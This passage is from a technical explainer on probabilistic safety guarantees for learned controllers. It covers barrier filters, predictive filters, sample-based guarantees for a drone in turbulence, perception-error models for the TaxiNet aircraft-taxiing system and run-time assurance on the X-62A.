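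The theorem therefore implies that the point never becomes negative. But if it starts at 1 and the variance of its movement grows by 1 per unit of time, it has a 32% chance of crossing zero within one unit of time and a 92% chance within 100. The condition limits the average movement towards danger, but not the random fluctuations around it.

Clark's proof contains a subtle error. He chose a level of h and divided time into intervals, each ending when h crossed that level. He proved that an inequality held in the first interval, and that if it held in one interval, it held in the next. He concluded that it held at all times, which follows only if the intervals together cover all of time. But once Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often in any period immediately afterward, however short. The successive crossing times in the proof are therefore all the same moment,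 so the induction goes through infinitely many intervals of zero length and never reaches any later time.

So and colleagues cite five papers that had used the claim. They also checked a related theorem in which the barrier function grows to infinity at the edge of the safe set. Its original proof had the same flaw, but they found a valid one. The theorem requires the controller to push the plant away from the edge more and more strongly as the plant approaches it. If the noise has constant strength, a push proportional to 1/h is enough, provided the constant of proportionality is large enough. A push proportional to 1/√h is not enough, even though it also grows without limit.

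Real motors can only push so hard, a problem that *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) had already identified. A digital controller also acts only at intervals, and Gaussian noise can push the plant out of the safe region between two commands. For such plants, *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) aims for safety with a given probability rather than with certainty.

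### Filters that plan ahead

A predictive safety filter checks a whole plan instead of a single step. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) describes a filter that, at each step, looks for a sequence of commands that starts as close as possible to the learned controller's command and brings the plant to a set of states known to be safe. The filter plans with a noise-free linear model and surrounds the planned path with a tube that should contain the real plant with a chosen probability, such as 99%, at each step. The whole tube must stay within the safe set. A simple feedback controller steers the plant back towards the planned path, which keeps the tube from growing without limit. If the filter cannot find a plan that starts with the learned command, it changes the command. The rest of the previous plan is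 always available as a backup, even after an unusually large disturbance, because the filter continues planning from the predicted state rather than the measured one. The filter can therefore work with unbounded noise, unlike the Black-Box Simplex design, which also stores a backup plan.

The guarantee applies to each step separately, so the risks add up over the horizon. If the tube contains the plant with 99% probability at each step and failures are independent, the probability of a violation within 600 steps would be 99.8%. To keep that probability to 1% however failures at different steps depend on each other, the designer would need a tube with a per-step probability of about 99.998%. Such a tube is wider and leaves less room for the learned controller. Wabersich and colleagues demonstrated their filter on a simulated car learning to follow a path. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety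 Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) extends the approach to plants modelled by neural networks.

### Comparing the three designs

| | Probabilistic shield | Barrier filter | Predictive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for each command | look up or add up stored risks | solve for one command | solve for a whole plan |
| Work in advance | calculate the risk in every relevant state | find a suitable function | find a tube and a final safe set |
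| Main difficulty with many state variables | the number of states grows exponentially | a good function is hard to find | the plan takes longer to compute |
| Main cause of unnecessary interventions | risk reserved for other possible runs | a poorly chosen function | a wide tube |
| Model needed | probability of every transition | next state for each command, and the noise | linear model, a limit on its error, and the noise |

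Shields are the fastest of these methods while the plant is running. In tests by Heck and colleagues, simple shields handled more than 2,000 commands a second, including the time taken by the simulation, and shields that learned between runs handled at least 700. For a drone with three commands, a barrier filter solves for three numbers at each step, while a predictive filter that plans 20 steps ahead solves for 60. Modern solvers can often do this fast enough, but the designer has to show that they always finish before the next command is due.

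The filters work better than shields when the plant has many state variables. A shield for a quadrotor, which has twelve, would need the same impossibly large grid as Safe-visor. Neither filter needs a grid, but both usually rely on simplified models. Cosner and colleagues could filter the walking robot's commands because they reduced its motion to three variables, and Wabersich and colleagues treat everything their linear model leaves out as a bounded error. A simpler model makes that error larger, so the filter intervenes more often.

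These papers do not test all three designs on the same plant, so it is hard to say which interferes least. The acceptance rate is also a poor way to compare them, because a filter that changes every command by 1% has an acceptance rate of zero even though its commands are almost the same as the learned controller's. The real drone in the previous section might have kept more of its network's behaviour with a filter, since its supervisor replaced more than 90% of the network's commands. But a filter that always picks the nearest permissible command can keep the plant close to the edge of the safe set, as it did in the heated room, while a fallback controller would bring it back to the middle.

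All three designs depend on the accuracy of their model, as Safe-visor does. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* allows for errors in the estimated probabilities, but its confidence level applies only if the plant still behaves as it did when the designer collected the samples.

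## A drone in turbulence: guarantees when the noise distribution is unknown

A Safe-visor sandbox calculates every risk from a noise distribution that the designer must supply. Suppose the noise in the heated room has a standard deviation of 0.25 °C, not the 0.2 °C that Zhong and colleagues assume. By hand calculation, the fallback controller's first step from 19.01 °C then carries a risk of about 2.7% instead of 0.8%. This exceeds the 1% risk budget for the full six hours within the first nine minutes, before the supervisor has accepted any command.

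This mistake is easy to make. If the true standard deviation is 0.25 °C, an engineer who estimates it from 20 measurements, or three hours of data, has more than a one in ten chance of getting 0.2 °C or less. The engineer can also estimate the standard deviation correctly but assume the wrong shape for the distribution. Suppose someone opens the door in 5% of steps, and the standard deviation is 0.61 °C in those steps and 0.15 °C in the rest. The overall standard deviation is still 0.2 °C, but the risk of the first step is about 1.2%.

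*Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise* (Badings, Abate and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that uses only recorded samples of the noise instead of a formula for it. A journal version, *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023), extends the method. The main example is a simulated drone that must fly through turbulence and reach a goal within 64 time steps without touching an obstacle. The method computes a controller for the drone rather than supervising an unverified one, so it corresponds to the fallback controller and the finite abstraction in a sandbox.

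### From samples to intervals

The drone has six state variables, three for position and three for velocity. Badings and colleagues divide part of the state space into 25,515 regions and count any state outside them as a failure. Each action in the finite model aims at the centre of one region. The controller calculates the commands that would bring the drone exactly there without noise, and an action is available in a region only if such commands exist for every state in that region. The drone takes three commands per time step, too few to set all six variables, so each action covers two time steps.

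The next state is then the chosen centre plus the noise, no matter where in its region the drone started. This avoids the rounding error that built up between the two cars and their abstraction. It also makes the recorded noise samples easy to use, because the computer can add each one to the centre and count how many of the results land in each region.

Dividing this count by the number of samples gives an estimate of the transition probability, but the estimate may be wrong by chance. Badings and colleagues therefore calculate an interval. If n of N samples land in a region, the ends of the interval, p_low and p_high, satisfy

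P(n or more of N samples land there, if the probability is p_low) = β / 2N

P(n or fewer of N samples land there, if the probability is p_high) = β / 2N

The interval contains the true probability with confidence at least 1 − β, whatever the noise distribution. It is wider than necessary, since the textbook Clopper–Pearson interval achieves the same confidence with β/2 on the right-hand side.

An interval Markov decision process is a Markov decision process with such intervals in place of exact probabilities. The planner assumes the true probabilities are the worst ones that fit inside the intervals and add up to 1. This table shows the calculation for a hypothetical action with 100 samples and β = 0.01.

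| Outcome | Samples | Interval | Worst case | Chance of success from there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drone moves closer to the goal | 60 | 40% to 78% | 40% | 95% |
| gust blows it back | 30 | 14% to 50% | 34% | 80% |
| drone hits an obstacle | 10 | 2% to 26% | 26% | 0% |

The planner first assigns each outcome the lower end of its probability interval, which accounts for 57% of the probability. It then gives as much of the rest as the intervals allow to the worst outcome, the obstacle, then to the next worst. The guaranteed chance of success is 65%, compared with 81% if the planner treated the sample proportions as exact. With 3,200 samples in the same proportions, the intervals shrink and the guarantee rises to about 78%. In each region, the planner picks the action with the highest guaranteed chance, working backwards from the horizon as in the earlier sections.

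### Two layers of probability

The result has the form "with confidence 1 − α, the drone succeeds with probability at least 75%". The 75% refers to future noise, which differs from flight to flight, while the confidence refers to the samples the engineer has already drawn. If those samples were unusually calm, the intervals are wrong for every flight. At 95% confidence, up to one in 20 teams that each collected their own samples could get a faulty guarantee.

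The risk of an accident includes both the violation probability that the sandbox allows and the chance that its noise samples were misleading. If a sandbox had a budget of 1% and a confidence of 95%, the chance of a violation in its first run could be almost 6%. To keep the total at 1%, a designer could allow 0.5% for each source of risk.

The overall confidence is also lower than the confidence in a single interval, because one wrong interval may spoil the result. Badings and colleagues prove in the journal version that

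α = β × (number of actions) × (number of states)

is sufficient. For the drone they set β to 0.01. With over 25,000 actions and as many states, this makes α about 6.5 million, so the theorem provides no overall confidence at all. The journal version also has a tighter count for regular grids, but it does not rescue this choice of β. An overall confidence of 95% would require a β of about 8 in 100 billion. That costs less than it might seem, because the width of the intervals depends only weakly on β. By hand calculation, about three times as many samples would give intervals of the same width.

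Badings and colleagues made this calculation for a satellite that has to approach another one while avoiding a third. They deliberately chose strong noise for this test. With 158,125 regions, a β of about 8 in a billion gives an overall confidence of 95%. From 3,200 samples, the method guaranteed a success probability of at least 56%, and the satellite succeeded in 74% of simulated runs.

### What the simulations showed

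The drone experiment used the Dryden gust model, a standard model in aeronautics, to generate turbulence. The number of samples started at 25 and doubled each round until the guarantee reached 75%, which took 3,200 samples in strong turbulence. The last round took about five and a half minutes and all eight rounds about 22, plus 15 minutes to set up the model. A faster set-up in the journal version takes about one minute. The drone took a short, narrow route between the obstacles in weak turbulence and a longer, safer one in strong turbulence.

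In 10,000 simulated flights for each number of samples, the drone always succeeded more often than the guarantee required. When the planner used the sample proportions as if they were exact, the drone succeeded much less often than predicted. A planner searches for the action with the best predicted result, so it tends to pick actions that look safer in the samples than they really are.

They report exact figures for a smaller problem, a spacecraft docking within eight steps.

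| Samples | Guaranteed, normal noise | Simulated, normal noise | Guaranteed, strong noise | Simulated, strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 44% | 100% | 19% | 59% |
| 100 | 81% | 100% | 36% | 63% |
| 400 | 95% | 100% | 52% | 59% |
| 1,600 | 98% | 100% | 62% | 65% |

The strong noise has ten times the variance. More samples bring the guarantee closer to the simulated rate but hardly improve the controller. An existing sampling method without confidence bounds predicted 40% under the strong noise and achieved 19%.

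With enough samples, not knowing the distribution weakens the guarantees only slightly. On a room-heating problem with 12,800 samples, the guarantees were similar to those of StocHy, a tool that requires the distribution as input. But a guarantee of 75% or even 98% is far below what most sandboxes need. The tests also did not use a real drone.

### Outcomes missing from the samples

Both papers assume that a region where no sample landed has probability zero, which breaks the guarantee. Suppose an action reaches the goal 99.5% of the time and hits an obstacle otherwise. There is a 61% chance that none of 100 samples hits the obstacle. The planner then includes only the successful outcome in its model and wrongly guarantees success with probability 1, whatever confidence level the designer asked for.

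The interval formula already provides the remedy. With no hits in 100 samples, the upper end for the obstacle is 9.4%, so the planner should guarantee only 90.6%. With 3,200 samples, the upper end is about 0.42%, but the drone takes up to 32 actions, and a risk of 0.42% each time would add up to about 12%. The simulated flights showed no such shortfall, but rare outcomes still matter for a sandbox with a risk budget of 1%.

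With this correction, the intervals could also be used in a sandbox, though neither paper does so. The repaired rule from the section on the room heater carries a risk budget b(k) from step to step. If the supervisor calculates e(k) with the worst probabilities in the intervals, the true average of the next budget is at most b(k), so the violation probability stays within η as long as the intervals are right. However, the intervals apply only to commands that aim at the centre of a region, so the supervisor would have to change each learned command to the nearest one that does, or compute wider intervals that cover every aim.

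### Gusts that persist

The method works for any noise distribution, but it assumes that the noise at each step is drawn independently from the same distribution. Badings and colleagues call independence a "practically reasonable assumption", but it is doubtful for wind. In the Dryden model itself, gusts build up and fade gradually, so a drone that has just been pushed to the left will probably be pushed to the left again. The drone model used in the proof draws noise independently at each step, so simulations of it cannot show what persistent gusts would do.

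Suppose that in the heated room each disturbance is, on average, half as large as the one before and in the same direction, but the long-run standard deviation is still 0.2 °C. A histogram of the noise would look the same as before. But if the last disturbance cooled the room by 0.3 °C and left it at 19.01 °C, the risk at the next step is 2.8% instead of 0.8%. Persistent noise is most dangerous when the room is at the edge of the safe set, because the draught that brought it there is probably still blowing.

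Persistence also makes the samples less informative. If hits in a region are correlated in the same way, 3,200 consecutive samples give only as much information as about 1,070 independent ones, and the calculated intervals are too narrow. Engineers can avoid this by leaving longer gaps between samples, but the noise during the flight is still not independent.

A better remedy is to add the wind to the state, as with the temperature of the walls in the first section. The remaining noise can then be independent again. The drone would have to measure or estimate the wind, and using five values for each of the three wind directions would increase the grid from 25,515 regions to more than three million.

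### Noise that changes

Wear, a new season or a different site can change the noise after the engineer has collected the samples. The confidence level does not cover such changes, because it accounts only for the risk of drawing unrepresentative samples from the old distribution. If the noise changes on a known schedule, the engineer can collect separate samples for each time step, as described in the journal version. Wear can also change how strongly the motors respond, and the method assumes that the model of this response is exact.

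Collecting more data can make the problem worse. In the heated room, the fallback controller's first step has a risk of 0.81%. An engineer would need roughly 6,000 measurements to show from samples alone, with 95% confidence, that this risk is below 1%. At nine minutes each, the measurements would take more than five weeks, and the weather is likely to change during that time.

Limiting how much the noise distribution can change would restore some guarantee. Suppose the probability of any event in one step changes by at most 1 percentage point. Over the drone's 32 actions, the probability of success can then fall by at most about 28 points, from 75% to 47%. Over 600 steps with a risk budget of 1%, a change of just 1 in 60,000 per step could double the risk. Badings and colleagues leave open how much of their guarantee would hold under a bounded change in the noise.

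Distributionally robust methods build such a limit into the design. They plan for the worst distribution in an ambiguity set, which contains every distribution within a chosen distance of the estimated one. A common choice is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Moving 1% of the probability by 1 °C adds 0.01 °C to this average, and so does moving 10% of it by 0.1 °C.

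In *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply this to a filter that switches from a high-performing controller to a certified backup. At run time the filter only searches for the best moment to switch. It simulates samples, counts the failures and compares their share with a threshold that allows for the ambiguity set. They tested it on models of a simple vehicle, a racing car and a fighter jet. The guarantee assumes that the real distribution lies inside the ambiguity set, so the designer still has to choose the set's size.

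An ambiguity set that is too large makes the filter very cautious. The two Gaussian distributions for the heated room, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.25 °C, are about 0.04 °C apart. A set of that size around the first distribution contains the second, for which the risk of the first step is 2.7%. But it also contains a distribution for which the risk is about 20%, because a small shift moves the many temperatures just above 19 °C to just below it.

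*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Adaptive Covariance Steering* (2025) describes an adaptive controller that makes the assumption true. It counteracts deviations while the plant runs, so that the real distribution stays within a set around the planned one.

### Learning from past errors

Conformal prediction uses recorded prediction errors to set a safety margin. If an engineer has recorded 99 errors and the next one comes from the same source, the next error has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error. The method needs no formula for the noise, but the past and future errors must be interchangeable.

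*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) applies the idea to whole runs of a filter that switches between two controllers. If k of N runs fail, the safety probability follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. If no run fails, the result matches that of the formula for counting test runs. The starting states must be drawn independently from the same distribution as in actual use.

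Adaptive conformal methods drop this requirement by adjusting the margin during operation, widening it after an error and narrowing it after a success. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses such a method to decide when a learned filter should take over from the main controller. These methods usually control the long-run share of wrong predictions, which is much weaker than a violation budget. An error rate of 1% allows six errors in 600 steps, and one may be enough to cause a crash. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) notes that adaptive methods generally give no probabilistic guarantee for control.

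That paper deals with changes the engineer causes by updating the controller. An update sends the plant into different states, so errors recorded under the old controller don't represent errors under the new one. The method calculates the largest shift an update could cause and widens the margin to cover it. This calculation relies on knowing how the controller changed, and nobody has the same information about future wind.

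## An aircraft taxiing by camera: guarantees when the state is measured with error

The supervisors in the earlier sections look up the risk at a measured state, such as 20.1 °C or 46 cm from the vehicle, and their proofs assume the measurement is exact. Many machines don't have sensors that accurate. TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that guides aircraft along taxiways, estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and its estimates are often wrong.

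*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a control loop in which a camera on the wing points towards the aircraft's nose. A learned network acts as the sensor, using each image to estimate the distance to the centre line (the cross-track error) and the angle between the aircraft and the line (the heading error). The controller is an ordinary formula that converts these two estimates into steering commands. The aircraft then moves, and the camera takes the next image.

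### A table of errors in place of the network

The safety rule is that the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it. Proving anything about this rule from first principles would require a model of every image the camera might take. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by replacing the camera and the network with a table of how often the network makes each error.

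They divided the position into five classes, from far left to far right, and the heading into three. Then they ran the network on 11,108 images with known positions and counted its outputs. In 7,035 of these images the aircraft was pointing straight ahead. The network classified 67.5% of them as "straight", 30.4% as "left" and 2.1% as "right".

With these percentages as probabilities, the whole loop becomes a Markov chain, a model that moves at random between a finite number of states. At each step the model draws an estimated position and heading from the table, the controller picks a command for that estimate, and the aircraft moves from its true state. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the exact probability of breaking the rule. The calculation took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop, because the size of the model depends on the number of classes, not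 the size of the network.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time guard that discards images on which the network is likely to be wrong. They had searched a separate set of images for patterns of activity inside the network that accompanied errors of more than one metre or five degrees. One such pattern occurred in 755 of 5,554 images, and the network was wrong on all 755. If the guard discards an image, the system takes another, and it aborts after ten discards in a row. About 82% of the images passed.

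The paper plots the resulting probabilities but doesn't list their values, so the last two rows of this table are hand calculations from its published model. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead.

| | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Position class correct | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Heading class correct | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Leaves the taxiway within three moves | 0.9% | 0.4% |
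| Leaves the taxiway within nine moves | 7.1% | 4.1% |

The guard roughly halves the risk, although it improves the network's accuracy by only a few percentage points. An aircraft leaves the taxiway only after several errors, so small reductions in each error rate compound.

A 7% risk in nine moves would be far too high for a real aircraft, and the crude model probably overestimates it. The network's average error was about 1.2 metres in position and 8 degrees in heading. Near the boundary between two classes, an error of that size counts as a wrong answer, and the model's controller then reacts as if the aircraft were in the middle of the wrong class.

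The model also treats some errors as impossible because they never occurred in the data. For example, none of the 629 images from the far right led the network to report a position on the left. But by the formula for counting test runs, 629 images rule out only error rates above about 0.5%. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but only for three moves, because longer runs exceeded their two-hour limit. They also had to exclude errors that never occurred in the data.

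### Errors that last longer than one frame

The model's most doubtful assumption is that errors are independent from frame to frame. A low sun or a worn centre line affects many frames in a row.

Suppose that a network misreads 10% of all images, and that the aircraft leaves the taxiway if it misreads two in succession. If the errors are independent, the probability for a given pair of frames is

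0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%

Now suppose that glare causes the errors, so that after one misread image the next is also misread 80% of the time. The probability becomes

0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, or 8%

The network still misreads 10% of images overall, so its error table is the same whether or not the errors are correlated. If one misread image were enough to cause an accident, correlation would help, because it lowers the chance of at least one error in the two frames from 19% to 12%. Taxiing is more like the case where one error is not enough, because the aircraft has time to correct a single wrong turn.

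In the TaxiNet model, nearly all of the 0.9% risk over three moves comes from one sequence of events. The controller first steers right although the aircraft is centred and straight, which has a probability of 26.6%. It then fails to steer back twice, with probabilities of 19.9% and 17.2%:

0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172 ≈ 0.009

These three mistakes nearly always happen because the network estimates the heading too far to the left. A camera that has slipped slightly on its mount could cause all three. In the worst case they would always occur together, and the same error table would be compatible with a risk of 17%.

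Errors that persist from one image to the next also weaken the guard. If its failures are independent, ten in a row should occur about once in 30 million attempts. But if the tenth image has the same glare as the first, taking another helps little. Another assumption of the model is that the aircraft stays still while the system tries again.

Testing the whole loop in a simulator avoids some of these problems, because the simulated sun stays in place from one frame to the next. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used the X-Plane flight simulator to search for runway scenarios in which Boeing's system failed. Retraining the network with the results eliminated several of the failures.

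### A supervisor with the same faulty sensor

A sandbox does not help if its supervisor relies on the same wrong estimate as the controller. Suppose the thermometer in the heated room shows 20 °C when the room is actually at 19.2 °C, and the unverified controller tries to turn the heater off. The supervisor calculates a 0.4% risk for the next step and may well accept the command, although the true risk is 89%.

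Rejecting the command would not solve the problem either, because the fallback controller reads the same thermometer. At a reading of 20 °C, it sets the heat to 0.3, the safest setting for that temperature. But the room is actually at 19.2 °C, where that setting leaves a 14% chance that the temperature falls below 19 °C within one step. With a correct reading, the fallback controller would have chosen nearly full heat, and the risk would have been 0.05%.

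The calculated risks are all correct for the displayed temperature. The proof fails because it assumes the display is right, and no check that uses only this reading can detect the error.

A second sensor can detect a dangerous position that the camera misses, provided that it fails for different reasons. If the camera misses a dangerous position 1% of the time and an independent sensor also misses it 1% of the time, both miss it in one case out of 10,000. But if fog blinds both sensors in 0.5% of cases, they miss it together at least 50 times as often. A second sensor also adds false alarms, each of which may stop the aircraft unnecessarily.

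### Monitors for a taxiing aircraft

Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a sandbox that Collins Aerospace built for Boeing's taxiing system. It follows the Simplex pattern, with three monitors that estimate the distance to the centre line without using the network:

- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's measured velocity over time. It is the preferred source.
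- The computer vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge detection. The system uses it if GPS is unavailable or less accurate.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, and takes over if the other two are unavailable.

A fourth monitor checks whether the current image resembles the network's training data, which helps the system decide when to resume after an intervention.

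The fallback is simple because a taxiing aircraft, unlike a flying one, can stop. A trusted component commands normal speed, slow speed or a halt, depending on the aircraft's position and where it would stop if it braked. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate. It also avoids some unnecessary halts, which the designers wanted to minimise because a stationary aircraft blocks the runway. They generated the trusted component, and the one that selects a monitor, from formal specifications with a proof of correctness.

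To provoke failures, they trained one version of the network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The light differed from the training images throughout each run, causing the kind of lasting error that an error table misses. In both tests the monitors intervened and, according to Cofer, kept the aircraft safe. He doesn't report the number of runs or any failure rates. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020), a paper on the same system, likewise calls it a demonstration of how such techniques could be used.

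The monitors also depend on one another. The vision monitor's estimate resets the GPS position, and the inertial monitor starts from the better of the other two estimates. If the vision monitor misidentifies the edge of the taxiway as the centre line, the error can spread to all three. But without these resets, small errors would accumulate. A sideways velocity error of 5 cm/s adds up to 3 metres in a minute, more than a third of the permitted 8 metres.

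More generally, Cofer questions whether engineers can always build monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network. Taxiing is a favourable case because the aircraft has a painted line to follow and can usually stop safely.

### A safety layer that borrows from the learned system

Road vehicles have a harder perception problem, because obstacles can appear anywhere. A design called Perception Simplex gives the car a separate obstacle detector that uses LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and a geometric method without any learning. The method is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

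y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. With k = 0.02 and b = 0.2 metres, for example, it will always detect a one-metre obstacle within 40 metres. If the car can brake at 5 m/s², it can then stop in time from any speed up to 20 m/s, ignoring delays. If the learned driver misses an obstacle, the safety layer brakes.

This makes the car stop for many obstacles that are not in its way. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the safety layer use one output of the learned system, the position of the lane markings. The car then brakes hard only for obstacles in its own lane, releases the accelerator for those in the next lane, and ignores those further away. The safety layer can also report a missed obstacle to the learned system, which can then try to plan a way around it.

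Safety standards normally forbid a trusted component from using unverified data, so Bansal and colleagues worked out when such use is acceptable. They drew the software as a graph in which arrows show how faults can spread. The safety layer may use a learned function if no path of arrows connects it to the obstacle detector, but it may not use anything upstream of the detector. If a faulty image-processing step makes the detector miss a lorry, a safety layer that relies on the same step may miss it too. The shared thermometer in the heated room is a special case of this problem.

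They tested the design in the CARLA driving simulator, with ten runs per case. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the learned driver's commands on an empty road and replayed them with a stationary obstacle added.

| | Learned driver alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in own lane: runs with a collision | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in own lane: routes completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
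| Obstacle in next lane: runs with a collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in next lane: routes completed | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| Average time of completed routes, next lane | 10.5 s | 15.3 s | 15.1 s |

Using the lane markings therefore removed most of the unnecessary stops. The learned driver in CARLA could not accept reports from the safety layer, so Bansal and colleagues tested the reporting in another simulator, nuPlan, where the car planned a way around the obstacle and finished its route in 29 of 39 runs.

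Ten runs without a collision are compatible with a collision probability of up to about 26%, so the safety claim depends on the proof. The proof assumes that all sensors work, that obstacles do not move towards the car, and that no other part of the system, including lane detection, fails at the same time as the obstacle detector. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, like a car with faulty brakes.

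That argument is weaker if one cause can disable both functions. In the CARLA tests, a single end-to-end network produced both the obstacle detections and the lane markings from the same camera and LiDAR data. The absence of a path between two functions in the graph does not make their errors statistically independent. Suppose both fail. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane fault alone causes an accident, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle causes one if nothing intervenes, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the safety layer. Bansal and colleagues calculate the accident probability as f₁ for Perception Simplex and

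f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

for Synergistic Simplex. They call the increase marginal, but it depends on the values. With f₁ = 0.1 and f₂ = f₃ = 0.5, the probability rises from 10% to 32.5%, compared with 55% for the learned driver alone.

### Deciding without knowing the state

If no sensor is reliable enough, the supervisor has to allow for several possible states at once. Conformal prediction, introduced in the previous section, can turn the network's single answer into a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) built a shield that allows a command only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. They tested it on a model of a simulated robot that follows a taxiway by camera, with the same 15 combinations of position and heading as the TaxiNet model.

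Raising the probability from 95% to 99.5% made the aircraft less likely to leave the taxiway but more likely to get stuck, because the larger sets often left no command that was acceptable in every state they contained. At 95%, some versions completed more runs than a shield that took the network's answer as correct.

Scarbro and colleagues could not prove a safety guarantee for the robot, because conformal prediction requires the images from operation to resemble those used for calibration. They had taken the calibration images at random positions on the taxiway, but a robot under a shield visits some positions far more often than others. They suggest collecting new images with the shield in place and repeating the process, but leave this for future work.

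A set of states does not show which of them is most likely. The fuller model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the controller receives only an observation o that depends at random on the hidden state. The latest observation does not have the Markov property, since earlier ones also contain information about where the aircraft is. The remedy is to replace the state with a belief b, which assigns each state its probability given everything observed so far. After a command u and a new observation o, the belief in state y becomes

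b′(y) = Z(o | y) Σ T(y | x, u) b(x) / C

Here T(y | x, u) is the probability of moving from x to y, and the sum runs over all states x. Z(o | y), taken from the error table, is the probability of observing o in state y. The constant C makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The recursions from the earlier sections still work in principle if beliefs replace states, but there are far too many beliefs to list. With 15 states and every probability rounded to a whole percentage point, there are about 3 × 10^17 possible beliefs.

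*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) avoids this calculation. It starts with an ordinary shield that lists the acceptable commands in each state. At run time, the supervisor adds up the belief in all the states where a proposed command is acceptable, and allows the command if the total is at least a threshold β. The error table comes from a limited number of images, so each entry is an interval, as in the turbulence example, and the supervisor has to account for every belief that the intervals permit.

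Their paper includes a small example, which applies to an aircraft that is either near the centre or near the edge. Before the next image, the probability that it is near the centre is between 40% and 60%. The network then reports "centre", which it does with a probability of 70% to 90% near the centre and 20% to 40% near the edge. The lowest possible belief in "centre" is

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 54%

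and the highest is 87%. If a command is acceptable only near the centre and β is 60%, the shield blocks it.

The number of corners of the exact set of possible beliefs can grow exponentially with the number of images. Scarbro and Mangal therefore enclose it in a larger, simpler set, with lower and upper limits on the probability of each state. As with the enclosures for the pendulum, the proof remains valid, but the extra beliefs may lead the shield to block harmless commands.

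If the true error rates lie within the intervals, every command the shield allows is provably acceptable in the true state with probability at least β. The designer chooses the confidence level at which all the intervals hold at once. As with the other designs, the remaining risks add up over the horizon.

Scarbro and Mangal tested their shields on four simulated problems, one based on TaxiNet, and report better safety than with earlier shields. The version with a proven guarantee was too slow for the largest models. A faster version samples possible beliefs instead of enclosing them all, but it lacks that guarantee.

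The belief calculation also treats every image as new evidence. Suppose the aircraft is equally likely to be at the centre or at the edge, and the network is right 80% of the time in both places. After one report of "centre", the belief in "centre" is 80%, and after two it is 94%. But if glare caused the first report and is still there, the second adds no information, and the belief should stay at 80%. The intervals cover such errors only if the error rate during glare still lies within them. An engineer could instead add glare to the hidden state, which would double the number of states from 15 to 30 and require a separate error table for images with glare.

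## Learned agents flying a fighter aircraft: what flight tests show

A taxiing aircraft can stop if its neural network fails, but a fighter in flight needs a pilot or another controller to take over. Since December 2022, learned controllers have flown the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental control software. Many of these controllers, which the Air Force calls agents, came from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency.

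### The limits around the agents

Experimental software on the X-62A sends commands to an interface module, which passes them on to the aircraft's own flight controls, rather than moving the control surfaces directly. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement for software that commands a roll rate and a load factor, the number of g the pilot feels. The neural network in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), which flew only a simulated X-62A, commanded engine power as well.

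The aircraft's supervisor is much older than the agents. It was proven in the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot in the cockpit. The safety pilot can also disengage an agent. This arrangement follows the Simplex pattern, with a person as the final fallback controller.

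The school did not change the trips when it introduced the agents. Bill Gray, its chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip, things seem to keep getting worse for a moment before slowly improving.

Because the trips do not depend on how an agent works, engineers can change the agents quickly. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports that engineers swapped agents in minutes and flew updated ones within hours, without airworthiness problems. *VISTA Software Enabled Control Overview*, an older set of slides from the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School, shows the same separation. It lists an experimental computer as not critical to flight safety and allows less than an hour to change its software.

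### From simulated dogfights to real ones

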